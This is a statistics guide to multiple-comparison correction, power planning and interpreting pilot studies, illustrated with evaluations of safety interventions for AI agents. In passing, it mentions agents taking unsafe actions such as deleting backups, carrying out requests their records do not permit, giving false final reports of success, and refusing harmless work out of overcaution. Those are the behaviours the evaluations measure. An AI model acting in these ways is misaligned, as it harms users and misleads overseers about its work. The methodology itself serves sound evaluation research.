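Evidence for Action gives similar advice on studying differences between population groups. It says that when earlier evidence or theory makes a difference likely, researchers should often assess it directly, without a joint test beforehand or a correction afterwards. This is reasonable when the prediction is well supported, but few predictions about new safety prompts have that much evidence behind them.

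Researchers disagree more about exploratory work. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* summarises the dispute while explaining its own methods. Some researchers advise correcting exploratory analyses, where chance findings are common, but not well-targeted tests where a miss is dangerous, as with an airport metal detector. Bender and Lange instead recommend correction only for well-targeted hypotheses, because exploratory tests often lack a clear structure. In *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001), they regretted that medical researchers underuse these procedures.

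Exploratory results need the most caution, but nobody can calculate a correction without knowing which comparisons belong to the family. It is better to label such results as exploratory and test the promising ones on new trials.

### A multilevel model instead

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, propose changing the estimates instead of the thresholds. A multilevel model treats the true effects of the five interventions as draws from one distribution, whose average and standard deviation, τ, it estimates from the data. It then moves each estimate towards the average:

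pooled estimate = average + [τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)] × (raw estimate − average).

Suppose the training appears to lower severity by 12 points, with a standard error of 4, and τ is also 4. The fraction in brackets is then 16 ÷ 32 = 0.5. If the average drop across the five interventions is 6 points, the training's estimate shrinks to 9, and if the average is zero, it shrinks to 6. A lucky result among useless interventions therefore shrinks a lot. Bonferroni would leave the estimate at 12 and widen its interval.

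A small evaluation with only five interventions gives a poor estimate of τ. With a standard error of 4 points for each comparison, the severity p-values from the earlier example of Holm's method correspond to drops of about 11.5, 10.2, 9.3, 8.7 and 4.7 points. The standard deviation of these drops is 2.6 points, slightly less than the 2.8 that noise alone would produce. The model's best estimate of τ is therefore zero, and all five interventions get the same estimated drop of about 9 points, so the reminder, with its p-value of 0.24, appears as effective as the training.

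That may be right, but it follows from assuming that the five interventions resemble each other, and a monitor that blocks commands has little in common with a repeated rule. The approach suits thirty wordings of one instruction much better. It also doesn't guarantee any particular family-wise error rate.

### Primary outcomes and fixed orders

A team can avoid much of the correction by choosing beforehand a primary outcome on which to base the study's main claim. Secondary outcomes add detail. MPOG (2025), a research group in anaesthesia, suggests that researchers with several outcome measures may prefer to choose a primary one, or a single global measure, rather than adjust p-values. If they still need to adjust, it suggests methods such as Benjamini–Hochberg. In the invented study on three models, making the unsafe rate the primary outcome reduces the largest possible main family from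 30 comparisons to 15. The team then cannot present a benefit that appears only in severity as its main result.

Fixed-order testing uses priorities more fully. The team ranks its comparisons before seeing the data, tests each in turn at the full alpha of 0.05, and stops at the first that is not significant. If the firm ranks the monitor first, followed by the training, instruction, plan and reminder, the earlier severity p-values are, in order, 0.020, 0.004, 0.011, 0.030 and 0.240. The first four interventions are significant, compared with two under Holm's method. If the firm had ranked the reminder first, testing would have stopped there with no significant results.

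The family-wise error rate stays at 5% because the team can make a false positive only if it makes one for the first useless intervention in the order, which it tests once at the 0.05 level.

Gatekeeping extends the idea to groups of comparisons, so that a later group is tested only if an earlier one passes. On a single model, for example, the team could test each of the five interventions for an effect on the unsafe rate at an alpha of 0.01 and, only if that is significant, test for an effect on severity at 0.01 as well. Each pair of tests has at most a 1% chance of any false positive, by the same reasoning as before, so the five pairs together have at most a 5% chance. The team can therefore test ten comparisons at the threshold for five. However, if a monitor turns disasters into small losses without lowering the unsafe rate, the team can't claim that it affects severity.

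### Fixing the family in advance

None of these guarantees holds if the team chooses the family, the primary outcome or the order after seeing the results. A team that has already seen p = 0.012 can easily find a reason to say that the reminder was not part of the study.

*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* measures how often choosing between analyses can produce a false positive. It uses simulated data with no association between a blood-oxygen measure and complications after surgery, and analyses each dataset in 48 ways. At least one analysis gave a false positive in about 70% of datasets of size 100 and in 76% of those of size 3,000, so a larger sample gave no protection. The minP method, which compares the smallest p-value from the 48 analyses with the smallest p-values expected by chance, reduced the rate to 5%. It works only if researchers declare every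 analysis they tried.

A dated, public preregistration should list every comparison, name the primary ones, state the correction for each family, and explain how the team will handle faulty trials.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) illustrates why the plan matters. The benchmark tests whether office agents carry out requests that a company's records do not permit. In one experiment, six models worked through 29 tasks, with and without a line in the request reminding them to check permission. The agent could settle whether the action was allowed with a single lookup in some versions, but had to combine several records in others. Before seeing any results, Zhao and Lin chose three primary comparisons of safety, to be corrected with Holm's method, and 60 secondary comparisons, to be corrected with Benjamini–Hochberg.

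| Primary comparison | Change in safe rate, with 95% interval | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the reminder, single lookup | +0.3 points (−2.6 to +2.9) | 0.84 |
| Effect of the reminder, several records | +2.3 points (−0.6 to +5.2) | 0.37 |
| Difference between those two effects | −2.0 points (−4.9 to +0.9) | 0.37 |

Zhao and Lin later found problems with four of the tasks. Without those tasks, the effect of the reminder with several records rose to 3.0 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 5.7 and a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.08. The interval excludes zero because, unlike the p-value, it is not adjusted for the three comparisons. An adjusted interval would need 98.3% coverage and, by the normal approximation, would extend just below zero.

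Zhao and Lin kept the original estimate as their main result because they had chosen the exclusion after seeing the data. Without a frozen plan, a team could easily have presented the exclusion as routine cleaning and this one comparison as the question it had planned to test from the start. Zhao and Lin also disclose their departures from the plan, including doing two rounds of runs when the original rule called for one.

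The 5% limit applies to each family, not to the whole paper. Zhao and Lin used Holm's correction in at least three other families, so the chance of at least one false positive across these four could be as high as 20%. Correcting each family separately is defensible because the families answer different questions, but a reader who picks the most striking result from the whole paper should allow for the higher risk of a false positive.

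In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) put seven primary comparisons in one family. The study varied the information and guarantees that agents get from their software tools, such as whether an agent can resume an interrupted operation or verify that an operation succeeded. The comparisons covered several such features, and each pooled the results of three language models.

All seven Holm-adjusted p-values were 0.0007, which is seven times the smallest p-value the permutation test could produce (about 0.0001), so the results would have been significant even in a family of several hundred comparisons. Pooling the models kept the family at seven comparisons instead of 21, but it can hide differences between models. For example, verification reduced false final reports by 28 percentage points overall, but Wang found that this benefit depended strongly on the model. Wang treated the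 comparisons within single models as secondary and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to them.

Wang fixed the analysis plan before looking at the combined results but did not register it publicly. The main outcomes were frozen before the language models ran, which left little room to change the family of comparisons afterwards. Readers still can't verify the timing as they could with a public registration. They can't yet verify it for *DEPUTYBENCH* either, because Zhao and Lin have not released their files.

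### Dropping comparisons from a family

A smaller family has looser thresholds, so rules for excluding comparisons need as much care as rules for including them. A rule is safe if it cannot favour small p-values when there is no effect. Bin Tareaf excludes comparisons with fewer than three runs on either side, which is safe because the rule depends only on the design.

The team can also safely drop comparisons that could never have been significant. Suppose it compares unsafe rates on three models, with 15 comparisons in the family, and one model almost never misbehaves. In each of that model's five comparisons, at most 3 of the 100 trials are unsafe. Even if all three were in the control, Fisher's test would give p = 0.24. These five comparisons can't produce a false positive, so the team can drop them and divide alpha by 10 instead of 15. The threshold for the smallest p-value rises from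 0.0033 to 0.005, and a p-value of 0.004 for the training becomes significant.

In a very small study with many outcomes, correction can make it impossible for any comparison to be significant. *High-dimensional randomization-based inference capitalizing on classical design and modern computing* describes a crossover experiment with 17 people, where no exact p-value can be smaller than 1 ÷ 2¹⁷, or about 0.0000076. With more than 6,553 outcomes, Bonferroni's threshold would be below that minimum.

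Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) dropped many more comparisons in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*. They had models reply to each other in forum conversations and compared, for instance, how often a model hedged its claims with different partners. Each comparison used the same opening posts on both sides, so they applied McNemar's test, which counts only the discordant pairs (those whose two outcomes differ). They excluded every comparison with fewer than 20 such pairs, which left 930 of their 1,758 primary comparisons. After Holm's correction, 452 of those 930 were significant.

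For a single comparison, the rule does not raise the false-positive rate. If the partner makes no difference, each discordant pair is like a fair coin toss, however many pairs there are, so keeping only comparisons with at least 20 doesn't favour lopsided results. This argument doesn't fully cover the whole family, because comparisons that share conversations may be related, but with 930 comparisons the effect is probably negligible. The researchers must also choose the cutoff of 20 without checking which cutoff gives the most significant results.

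Zhang and colleagues' justification for the rule is weaker. They call it conservative because, they say, the excluded tests had no power to detect even the largest plausible effect. But if 17 discordant pairs all go the same way, p = 2 ÷ 2¹⁷ = 0.000015, which is below 0.000028, the strictest threshold for all 1,758 comparisons.

The exclusion also made it easier for the remaining comparisons to reach significance. After 452 significant results, the next threshold was 0.05 ÷ 478 = 0.00010, but it would have been 0.05 ÷ 1,306 = 0.00004 with all 1,758 comparisons in the family. The reported share of significant comparisons, 48.6%, is a share of those that remained, and the 452 are 26% of the original total. None of this undermines the main finding, an 18-point difference in hedging from an experiment with 1.6 million conversations.

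Rules that depend on the observed effect break the guarantee. Suppose all five interventions have no effect. The team drops every comparison with an uncorrected p-value above 0.20, then applies Holm's method to the rest. If the tests are independent, the family-wise error rate is about 16% instead of 5%.

A less obvious mistake is to drop models that rarely misbehaved in the control condition, to avoid a floor effect. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 20% in both conditions on every model, and the team keeps only the models with at least 10 unsafe actions in 50 control trials. The remaining control rates average 24%, because the models kept are more likely to have had a high control count by chance. A useless intervention then appears to lower the unsafe rate by 4 percentage points. Selecting models by their total number of unsafe actions across both conditions avoids this bias, because unsafe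 actions in either condition count equally towards keeping a model.

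## How does correction change the number of trials needed?

The number of trials a study needs also depends on the number of tests in the family. A team that plans for an alpha of 0.05 and then applies Holm's correction will have less power than it expected.

### Planning for the first threshold

With five comparisons, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01. In the formula for comparing two rates, this raises the first z value from 1.96 to 2.576. For 80% power, the multiplier rises from 7.85 to (2.576 + 0.842)² = 11.68, so the study needs 49% more trials per condition.

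| Comparisons in the family | First threshold | Increase in trials | 50% to 25% | 40% to 16% | 10% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | none | 55 | 52 | 432 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 49% | 82 | 76 | 643 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 70% | 94 | 87 | 733 |
| 15 | 0.0033 | 82% | 100 | 93 | 785 |
| 30 | 0.0017 | 102% | 112 | 104 | 874 |

The last three columns give trials per condition. The invented study's six conditions would need 492 trials in total, instead of 330, to detect a drop from 50% to 25%.

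The first few comparisons add the most trials. Going from one comparison to five adds 27 trials per condition for that halving, and going from five to thirty adds only 30 more. A bell curve's tails thin out quickly, so a small increase in the required difference makes false positives much rarer.

In *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019) recommend using Bonferroni's threshold, which is the same as Holm's first, to plan clinical trials with several main outcomes. A team that follows this advice has at least 80% power to detect any intervention with the planned effect, whatever effects the other interventions have. Holm's later thresholds can only increase that power.

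### When a study is too small for its family

Correction reduces power much more when there are only ten trials per condition. If an intervention has no unsafe trials, the control needs five for Fisher's test to reach 0.05. With five comparisons, the strictest threshold is 0.01, and six against none gives p = 0.0108, so the control needs seven. A control with a true unsafe rate of 50% produces seven or more unsafe trials in ten only 17% of the time, compared with 62% for five or more. A study of this size would therefore usually fail to detect an intervention that removes the behaviour completely.

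Boschloo's test is better here because it gives p = 0.0035 for six unsafe trials against none. Six unsafe control trials are therefore enough for a significant result, and the chance of detecting a complete cure is 38%. Running a few more trials also raises power considerably. Fisher's test needs 17 trials per condition for 80% power at the 0.01 threshold, compared with 12 without correction.

In even smaller studies, no result can be significant. Holm's method rejects no hypotheses unless at least one p-value meets the first threshold, so the smallest p-value that the Mann–Whitney test can produce without ties limits how many tests the family can include.

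| Trials per condition | Smallest two-sided p-value | Largest family in which it can pass Holm's first step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 23 |
| 7 | 0.0006 | 85 |

With four trials per condition and two interventions, neither intervention would be significant under Holm–Bonferroni even if both separated completely from the control, though Hochberg's method would count both as significant. With five trials per condition and five interventions, an intervention must separate completely to be significant, because one pair of trials in the wrong order raises the p-value to 0.016. With six trials, an intervention can still be significant with two of the 36 pairs in the wrong order.

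Studies that use scenarios as the unit of analysis have similar limits. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test needs at least six scenarios to reach 0.05 and eight to reach 0.01. The paired t-test has no such minimum, but its threshold rises steeply when there are few scenarios. With five, the average drop must be at least 2.8 standard errors to reach 0.05 and 4.6 to reach 0.01. The drop of 3.2 standard errors in the earlier five-scenario example would no longer be significant if the instruction were one of five interventions.

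### Power for one, for any and for all

With several comparisons, "80% power" can mean an 80% probability of detecting one named effect, at least one effect, or every effect. *Platform Trials* (2023), a study of clinical trials with a common control, calls these marginal, disjunctive and conjunctive power.

Each kind of power suits a different decision. If the firm wants to know whether to pay for the monitor, it needs power for that one comparison. If it would be satisfied with any safeguard that works, it needs power to detect at least one effect. If it plans to install all five safeguards together and wants evidence that each contributes, it needs power to detect all five effects, although it would also have to test the safeguards in combination.

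Suppose all five interventions halve the unsafe rate from 50% to 25%. Using the normal approximation and allowing for the shared control, 80% power requires the following:

| Goal | Threshold | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Detect at least one of the five | 0.01 | 46 |
| Detect one named intervention | 0.01 | 82 |
| Detect all five | 0.05 for each | 84 |

The third row uses an uncorrected alpha because the claim requires every test to be significant.

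The first row is the best case, in which all five interventions work. If only one works, the probability of detecting at least one real effect is the probability of detecting that one, so the team needs 82 trials per condition again. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) gives an example with three treatments and a Bonferroni correction. In that example, the probability of detecting at least one effect is 72% when only the first treatment works, 89% when the first two work and 96% when all three do.

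Power for at least one effect also depends on how closely the comparisons are related. If the five comparisons were independent, 28 trials per condition would be enough instead of 46. With a shared control, an unusually good run of control trials makes all five interventions look worse at once, so there are fewer separate chances to detect an effect. Vickerstaff and colleagues found the same pattern in studies with four outcomes. To detect at least one small effect (d = 0.2) with 90% power, a study needs 325 people per group if the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 and 529 if the correlation is 0.8. Detecting one specific effect of the four takes 716 per group.

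Detecting every real effect gets harder as more interventions work, because more tests have to reach significance. *A preplanned multi-stage platform trial for discovering multiple superior treatments* (2023) proves that, for its trial design, the power to detect every effective treatment is lowest when all the treatments work.

### Why Holm's power depends on the other interventions

Under Bonferroni, the power to detect the monitor's effect depends only on the monitor and the control, but under Holm's method it also depends on the other four interventions, because each significant result loosens the next threshold.

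Suppose that the team plans without correction and runs 55 trials per condition, and that the monitor reduces the unsafe rate from 50% to 25%. Suppose also that some of the other interventions have such large effects that the study is certain to detect them, and the rest have no effect.

| Other interventions with obvious effects | Monitor's threshold | Power to detect the monitor's effect |
|---|---|---|
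| 0 | 0.0100 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.0125 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.0167 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.0250 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.0500 | 80% |

(These figures ignore the small chance that a false positive for a useless intervention loosens the threshold further.)

Holm's method treats the smallest p-value exactly as Bonferroni does, so it has the same probability of finding at least one effect. Its extra power comes from the later comparisons. In simulations by Vickerstaff and colleagues with four independent outcomes and a real effect on each, the power for a single outcome was about 80% without correction, 62% under Bonferroni and 73% under Holm.

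In *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)*, Hunter, Miratrix and Porter (2021) warn against planning a study as if every effect were real. Researchers tend to do this because they choose outcomes that they expect to change. In an example based on a trial of an American school programme, Hunter and colleagues planned to test five related measures of attendance with Holm's correction. They would have an 80% chance of detecting at least one effect if the programme improved all five measures by 0.081 standard deviations. If it had no effect on two of them, the other three had to improve by 0.091 to give the same chance. An 80% chance of detecting the effect on one particular measure required an improvement of 0.106.

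The three kinds of power can differ widely within a single study. In a smaller version of the same example, the power to detect each effect was 70% without correction. With Holm's correction, it fell to 53%, and the chance of detecting at least one effect was 81%. The chance of detecting all five was 33%, even without correction. Reporting only the 81% would make the study sound well powered, even though it would miss any given effect almost half the time.

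A safety team should be at least as cautious, because many of its interventions may do nothing. Unless it has strong evidence that the other interventions work, it should plan for Holm's first threshold and not rely on any gain from the later ones.

### Dividing 300 trials

Often the budget is fixed and the team has to decide how many interventions to test. With 300 trials, a control rate of 50% and equal groups, the smallest fall that the study can detect with 80% power at Holm's first threshold is as follows:

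| Interventions | Trials per condition | First threshold | Detectable fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.0100 | 31 points |
| 4 | 60 | 0.0125 | 28 points |
| 3 | 75 | 0.0167 | 25 points |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0250 | 21 points |
| 1 | 150 | 0.0500 | 16 points |

Most of the improvement comes from more trials per condition rather than the looser threshold. With 100 trials per condition and a threshold of 0.01, the smallest detectable fall would be about 23 points.

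Dropping interventions therefore makes the study more sensitive, but the team may drop the one that works. Suppose exactly one of the five halves the unsafe rate from 50% to 25%. If the team tests all five, it has a 54% chance of detecting that effect. If it tests only two and the effective one is among them, the chance is 94%. If the team picks the two at random, it keeps the effective one only 40% of the time, so its overall chance of detecting the effect falls to 38%. Cutting the list to two is worthwhile only if the team has at least a 57% chance of keeping the effective one.

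On the firm's server, the team might reasonably drop the reminder, because it repeats a rule already in the instruction. Dropping the monitor or the training on a hunch would be harder to justify, since they work in quite different ways. The team must choose before running the trials that it will test.

A team also has to allow for trials that fail. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026), an experiment with six versions of a prompt, assigned about 200 tasks to each version, but failed calls to the model left only 59 to 61 per version for the analysis. With five interventions and a control rate of 50%, a loss of that size would raise the smallest detectable fall from about 17 percentage points to about 29. Failures that are more common under one intervention can also bias the comparison, which extra trials won't fix.

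### A larger control group

When every intervention is compared with the same control, giving the control more trials than each intervention works better than an equal split. An extra control trial makes all five comparisons more precise, while an extra monitor trial helps only one.

With n₀ control trials, n trials of each of k interventions and the same spread in every condition, the variance of each comparison is proportional to 1/n₀ + 1/n. Adding one control trial lowers the sum of the k variances by about k ÷ n₀². Adding one trial to a single intervention lowers it by about 1 ÷ n². The split is best when these two gains are equal, which gives

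n₀ = √k × n.

For five interventions, the control should have √5 ≈ 2.24 times as many trials as each intervention. With a budget of 300 trials, that is about 93 for the control and 41 for each intervention.

*Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Chandereng, Wei and Chappell, 2018) derives this result and a formula for the gain over an equal split. For five interventions, 300 trials under the better split give the same precision as about 344 divided equally, a gain of about 15%. With a control rate of 50%, the smallest detectable fall shrinks from 31 percentage points to about 28. For two interventions, the gain is only 3%.

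A larger control group leaves fewer trials for each intervention, which makes any comparisons between interventions less precise. The smaller groups also give less information about the risk that remains with each safeguard. No deletions in 41 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, compared with 6% for 50 trials. For severity scores, unequal groups are a reason to use the permutation version of the Brunner–Munzel test.

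The ideal split gives more trials to noisier conditions. Each intervention's share should be proportional to its standard deviation, and the control's to √k times its own. But Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, warns against estimating those standard deviations from a small pilot. If every pilot trial in one condition gives the same outcome, its estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns it no trials in the main study. This could easily happen with an effective safeguard, which might have no unsafe actions in ten pilot trials. Yamin's alternative adjusts the split only as far as the pilot's precision justifies, and with an uninformative pilot it gives the √k split. For a small evaluation, using the √k split from the start is simplest.

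### Power by simulation

The formulas above assume independent trials and a normal approximation. They become unreliable when a study combines several scenarios, an exact test, unequal groups and Holm's correction. Simulation can handle all of these together. The team writes a program that generates data under stated assumptions, analyses the data as planned, and counts how often the analysis succeeds.

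For a study with several scenarios and five interventions, the steps are:

1. Choose the control's typical unsafe rate and the true effect of each intervention, setting some effects to zero. Also choose how much the unsafe rate and each intervention's effect vary between scenarios.
2. Draw a difficulty for each scenario and, for each intervention, an effect in that scenario. Convert these into a probability of an unsafe action for every combination of scenario and condition.
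3. Draw the planned number of trials for each combination, making each trial unsafe with that probability.
4. Run the planned test for each intervention against the control, which gives five p-values.
5. Apply Holm's method and record which interventions are significant.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 5,000 times with new random draws.
7. Count the share of simulated studies in which the monitor is significant, in which at least one effective intervention is, and in which all the effective ones are.

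The last step gives all three kinds of power from the same simulations. If the study has only one scenario, the team can skip step 2 and use the same probability for every trial in a condition. For severity scores, the team draws scores in step 3 instead of yes-or-no outcomes, with a realistic share of zeros.

The estimated power has a standard error of √(power × (1 − power) ÷ number of simulations). For 80% power and 5,000 simulations, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 5,000) = 0.0057, or about 0.6 percentage points. That is precise enough for planning, since the assumptions in step 1 are usually far less certain. With 100 simulations, the standard error would be 4 percentage points.

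The team should also run the program with every true effect set to zero. At most about 5% of the simulated studies should then have at least one significant result. A much higher share means the planned analysis is faulty, for example because it treats repeated trials of the same scenario as independent.

Simulation can also show when correction requires more extra trials than the 49% rule suggests. Suppose the study has ten scenarios with five trials each per condition, and the variation in the earlier five-scenario table is typical. A paired t-test for an average drop of 24 points then has about 70% power at an alpha of 0.05, but only about 40% at 0.01.

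To choose a sample size, the team repeats the simulation for several sizes and picks the smallest with enough power. It should also vary the assumptions, especially the number of interventions that work. Hunter and colleagues speed up their simulation by drawing test statistics directly instead of simulating individual outcomes. This requires knowing how the statistics are distributed, so simulating each trial is safer when there are only ten or twenty yes-or-no trials per condition.

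*SPRING-5* (2026), which compares ways of improving the documentation that agents use to operate software tools, reports a power simulation of this kind. With 20 groups of related tools as the units of analysis, the simulation gives 54% power to detect a difference of 0.20 in the cost ratio between two methods and 19% power to detect a difference of 0.10. For 80% power, the benchmark would need about 39 groups for the larger difference and 162 for the smaller. The usual formula gives similar numbers for one comparison at an alpha of 0.05. At the first Holm–Bonferroni threshold for five comparisons, the requirement of 39 groups would rise to about 58. *SPRING-5* concludes that it cannot rank three of its methods whose results are close together, and argues that benchmarks with this problem should report it instead of publishing a ranking.

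### Software for planning

Several free tools automate parts of this work. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduces sk-power, an open-source Python library for planning evaluations of language models and other text-processing systems. It simulates evaluation scenarios, estimates minimum detectable effects and assesses whether reported gains are reliable. Its interface resembles that of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. Whichever tool a team uses, it should check that the simulated analysis includes the planned correction. Without it, the tool will give about 55 trials per condition to detect a drop from 50% to 25%, when a study with five interventions needs 82.

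Hunter and colleagues' R package, PUMP, includes Holm's correction and reports all three kinds of power. But it is designed for trials that measure one intervention's effects on several outcomes, often with pupils grouped in schools, and for analysis with regression models.

The tool in *A web application for the design of multi-arm clinical trials* (2019) is closer to the invented study, since it handles yes-or-no outcomes and several treatments with a shared control. It offers Dunnett's correction and lets the user choose the size of each treatment group relative to the control. But its tests are one-sided, so a team that also wants to detect interventions that backfire needs more trials than the tool calculates.

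## What can a pilot's results establish?

Effect estimates from a pilot with ten or twenty trials per condition are too imprecise to publish as findings or to use for planning the next study.

### Why significant results exaggerate

Suppose the instruction lowers the true unsafe rate from 50% to 25%, and the pilot has 20 trials per condition. The standard error of the difference is √[(0.25 + 0.1875) ÷ 20] = 14.8 points. Under the normal approximation, an observed drop must be about 29 points or more to be significant. The true drop is 25 points, so every significant drop overstates it.

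| Trials per condition | Smallest significant drop | Power | Average significant drop | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 points | 22% | 53 points | 2.1 times |
| 20 | 29 | 39% | 39 | 1.6 |
| 55 | 17 | 80% | 28 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 13 | 97% | 26 | 1.0 |

The estimates are unbiased, averaging 25 points across all pilots of 20 trials per condition. The exaggeration appears when people look only at the significant estimates, and correcting for multiple comparisons makes it worse. At the first Holm threshold for five interventions, an observed drop must be at least 38 points to be significant, and the significant drops average 46 points.

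Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error and find that it becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. Below about 10%, significant results also start to point in the wrong direction, a Type S (sign) error. Suppose the reminder lowers the unsafe rate only from 50% to 48%. With 20 trials per condition, about 5% of pilots give a significant result. More than a third of those results show the reminder making the agent less safe, and the average size of the reported change is 37 percentage points, about 18 times the true change.

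A study can have thousands of observations and still be too small to estimate a small effect reliably. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Known influences on the sex of babies mostly change the chance of a girl by around 1 point. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the effect about eightfold.

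Card and colleagues applied this argument to language processing. In their dialogue-system example, the true preference is 65%. Among surveys that reach significance under an exact test, the average preference is 76% with 25 people and 66.5% with 100. They also compared the gains that papers claimed on common benchmarks with the gains those benchmarks could detect. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, the average claimed gain was 0.63 points, but 80% power required a gain of about 1.62 points. They advise scepticism about whether a significant gain on such a test set will hold up on new data.

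Researchers disagree about how useful these calculations are, because they require a guess at the true effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, recommends reporting the critical effect size (the smallest observed effect that would be significant) or an estimate adjusted for bias. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since described the calculations as having mainly "rhetorical value". For a small evaluation, the critical effect size is probably enough. If nobody on the team believes that one line of instructions could prevent 29 unsafe actions in 100 runs, a significant result from this pilot probably overestimates the effect.

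### Planning the next study from the pilot's effect

A team that uses the effect size from a significant pilot to plan its main study will usually run too few trials. In the example, the average significant pilot shows a fall from 50% to 11%. The sample-size formula then gives 18 trials per condition, fewer than the pilot had, and the true effect would reach significance in only 36% of studies that size.

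The problem remains even if the team uses every pilot result, significant or not. Suppose the team can run at most 100 trials per condition and drops any intervention whose pilot effect would require more. With 20 pilot trials per condition, it drops the instruction about 30% of the time, although 55 trials per condition would have been enough. When it continues, it plans for 80% power but gets about 60% on average, because the pilots that lead to a main study tend to overestimate the effect.

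Kraemer, Mintz and colleagues (2006), in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations*, warned of these two outcomes: researchers abandon studies worth doing, and the studies they do run have too little power. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call the second problem follow-up bias. In their simulations, it left main studies underpowered even when there was no publication bias.

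The same thing happens when a team repeats another team's published evaluation. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, explains that published effects tend to be too large when only significant results get published. Lakens describes Simonsohn's later rule of using 2.5 times the original sample. If the original study had 50 trials per condition, the team repeating it would run 125 per condition.

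Pilots can also bias the choice of scenario. *A call for greater transparency in piloting* (Handley-Miner, Bochynska and colleagues, 2025) describes how psychologists who try several designs tend to scale up the one that happened to give a large effect. If the firm pilots the instruction in five scenarios and keeps the one where it worked best, a larger study of that scenario may confirm a real effect that is much weaker in the other four. Readers can allow for this only if the team also reports the results from those four.

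It is better to plan for the smallest effect that would matter, as the US government health research centre NCCIH recommends in its guidance *Pilot Studies*. Gelman and Carlin object that this effect may be larger than the true one, in which case the study will again be too small. But the firm loses little by missing an effect too small to change its decision. Their objection matters more if the result is significant anyway, because the estimate will then be inflated.

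### Using a pilot as a screen

Many researchers test for significance in pilots. *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* cites a survey in which 21 of 26 pilot studies did so. It also describes proposals to use much looser thresholds in preliminary work, such as a one-sided alpha of 0.2 or 0.25.

A loose threshold can be useful when a team has more candidate safeguards than it can test properly. With 20 trials per condition and an unsafe rate of 50% in the control, the team could keep any safeguard that has at least three fewer unsafe trials than the control. This rule has about an 80% chance of keeping a safeguard that halves the unsafe rate and about a 21% chance of keeping a useless one. Because some useless safeguards will pass, the team then needs to test those it keeps on new trials. NCCIH would leave inferential statistics out of pilots altogether. That is sound advice for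 claims about whether an intervention works, but here the team uses the threshold only to choose which safeguards to test next.

### What a pilot does measure

NCCIH says that a pilot can answer the question "Can I do this?" but not "Does this intervention work?" In a behavioural evaluation, a pilot can give rough estimates of how often the control misbehaves, how much severity scores vary, how closely the grader agrees with a person and how many runs fail.

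| Quantity | Pilot estimate | 95% interval, 10 trials | 95% interval, 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control's unsafe rate | 40% | 17% to 69% | 22% to 61% |
| Standard deviation of severity | 20 points | 14 to 37 | 15 to 29 |
| Grader's agreement with a person | 90% | 60% to 98% | 70% to 97% |
| Failed runs | 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 16% |

(The intervals for the standard deviation assume bell-shaped scores.)

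The uncertainty in a pilot's estimates has a large effect on the planned sample size. If 20 control trials give an unsafe rate of 40%, detecting a halving of that rate takes 79 trials per condition. If the true rate is at one end of the confidence interval, it takes 38 or 175. For severity, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 63 trials per condition if the standard deviation is 20 points, but between 37 and 134 across the confidence interval from 20 pilot trials. The team should calculate the sample size for several values in the interval and plan for one of the less favourable ones if it can run that many trials.

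*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* discusses a common rule of thumb that pilots should have 12 participants per group. The rule is based on how precisely 12 observations estimate a variance, so it does not justify testing an effect on 12 trials per condition.

The control's results are the most useful for planning. Boston University's *Design considerations for pilot studies in clinical and translational research* (2018) repeats Kraemer's suggestion to take estimates only from the control group and then assume a meaningful effect. If the control deletes the backup in 40% of the pilot's trials, the firm can use that rate as its baseline and choose the fall it wants to detect, such as a fall to 20%, instead of estimating it from the pilot.

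The team can combine all six conditions to assess failed runs and grading. No failures in 120 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, although combining the conditions could hide a fault that affects only the monitor. Setting targets in advance, as NCCIH advises, also helps. One target could be that fewer than 5% of runs fail.

### When a result is not significant

A pilot's non-significant results are as easy to misread as its significant ones. Suppose the team also checks whether the instruction makes the agent overcautious, and the agent refuses to clear harmless temporary files in 6 of 20 control trials and 8 of 20 trials with the instruction. Fisher's test gives p = 0.74, but this does not rule out a large increase in needless refusals, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 18 percentage points to a rise of 36.

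Researchers sometimes try to settle the matter by calculating "observed power", which is the power the study would have if the true effect equalled the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this adds nothing, because the p-value determines it completely. For a two-sided test with a normal approximation and an alpha of 0.05:

- p = 0.74 gives observed power of 6%
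- p = 0.20 gives 25%
- p = 0.05 gives 50%
- p = 0.01 gives 73%

A non-significant result therefore nearly always comes with low observed power. Of two non-significant studies, the one with the smaller p-value has the higher observed power. A reader who treats high observed power as support for "no effect" would conclude that this study supports it more strongly, even though its data fit that conclusion less well.

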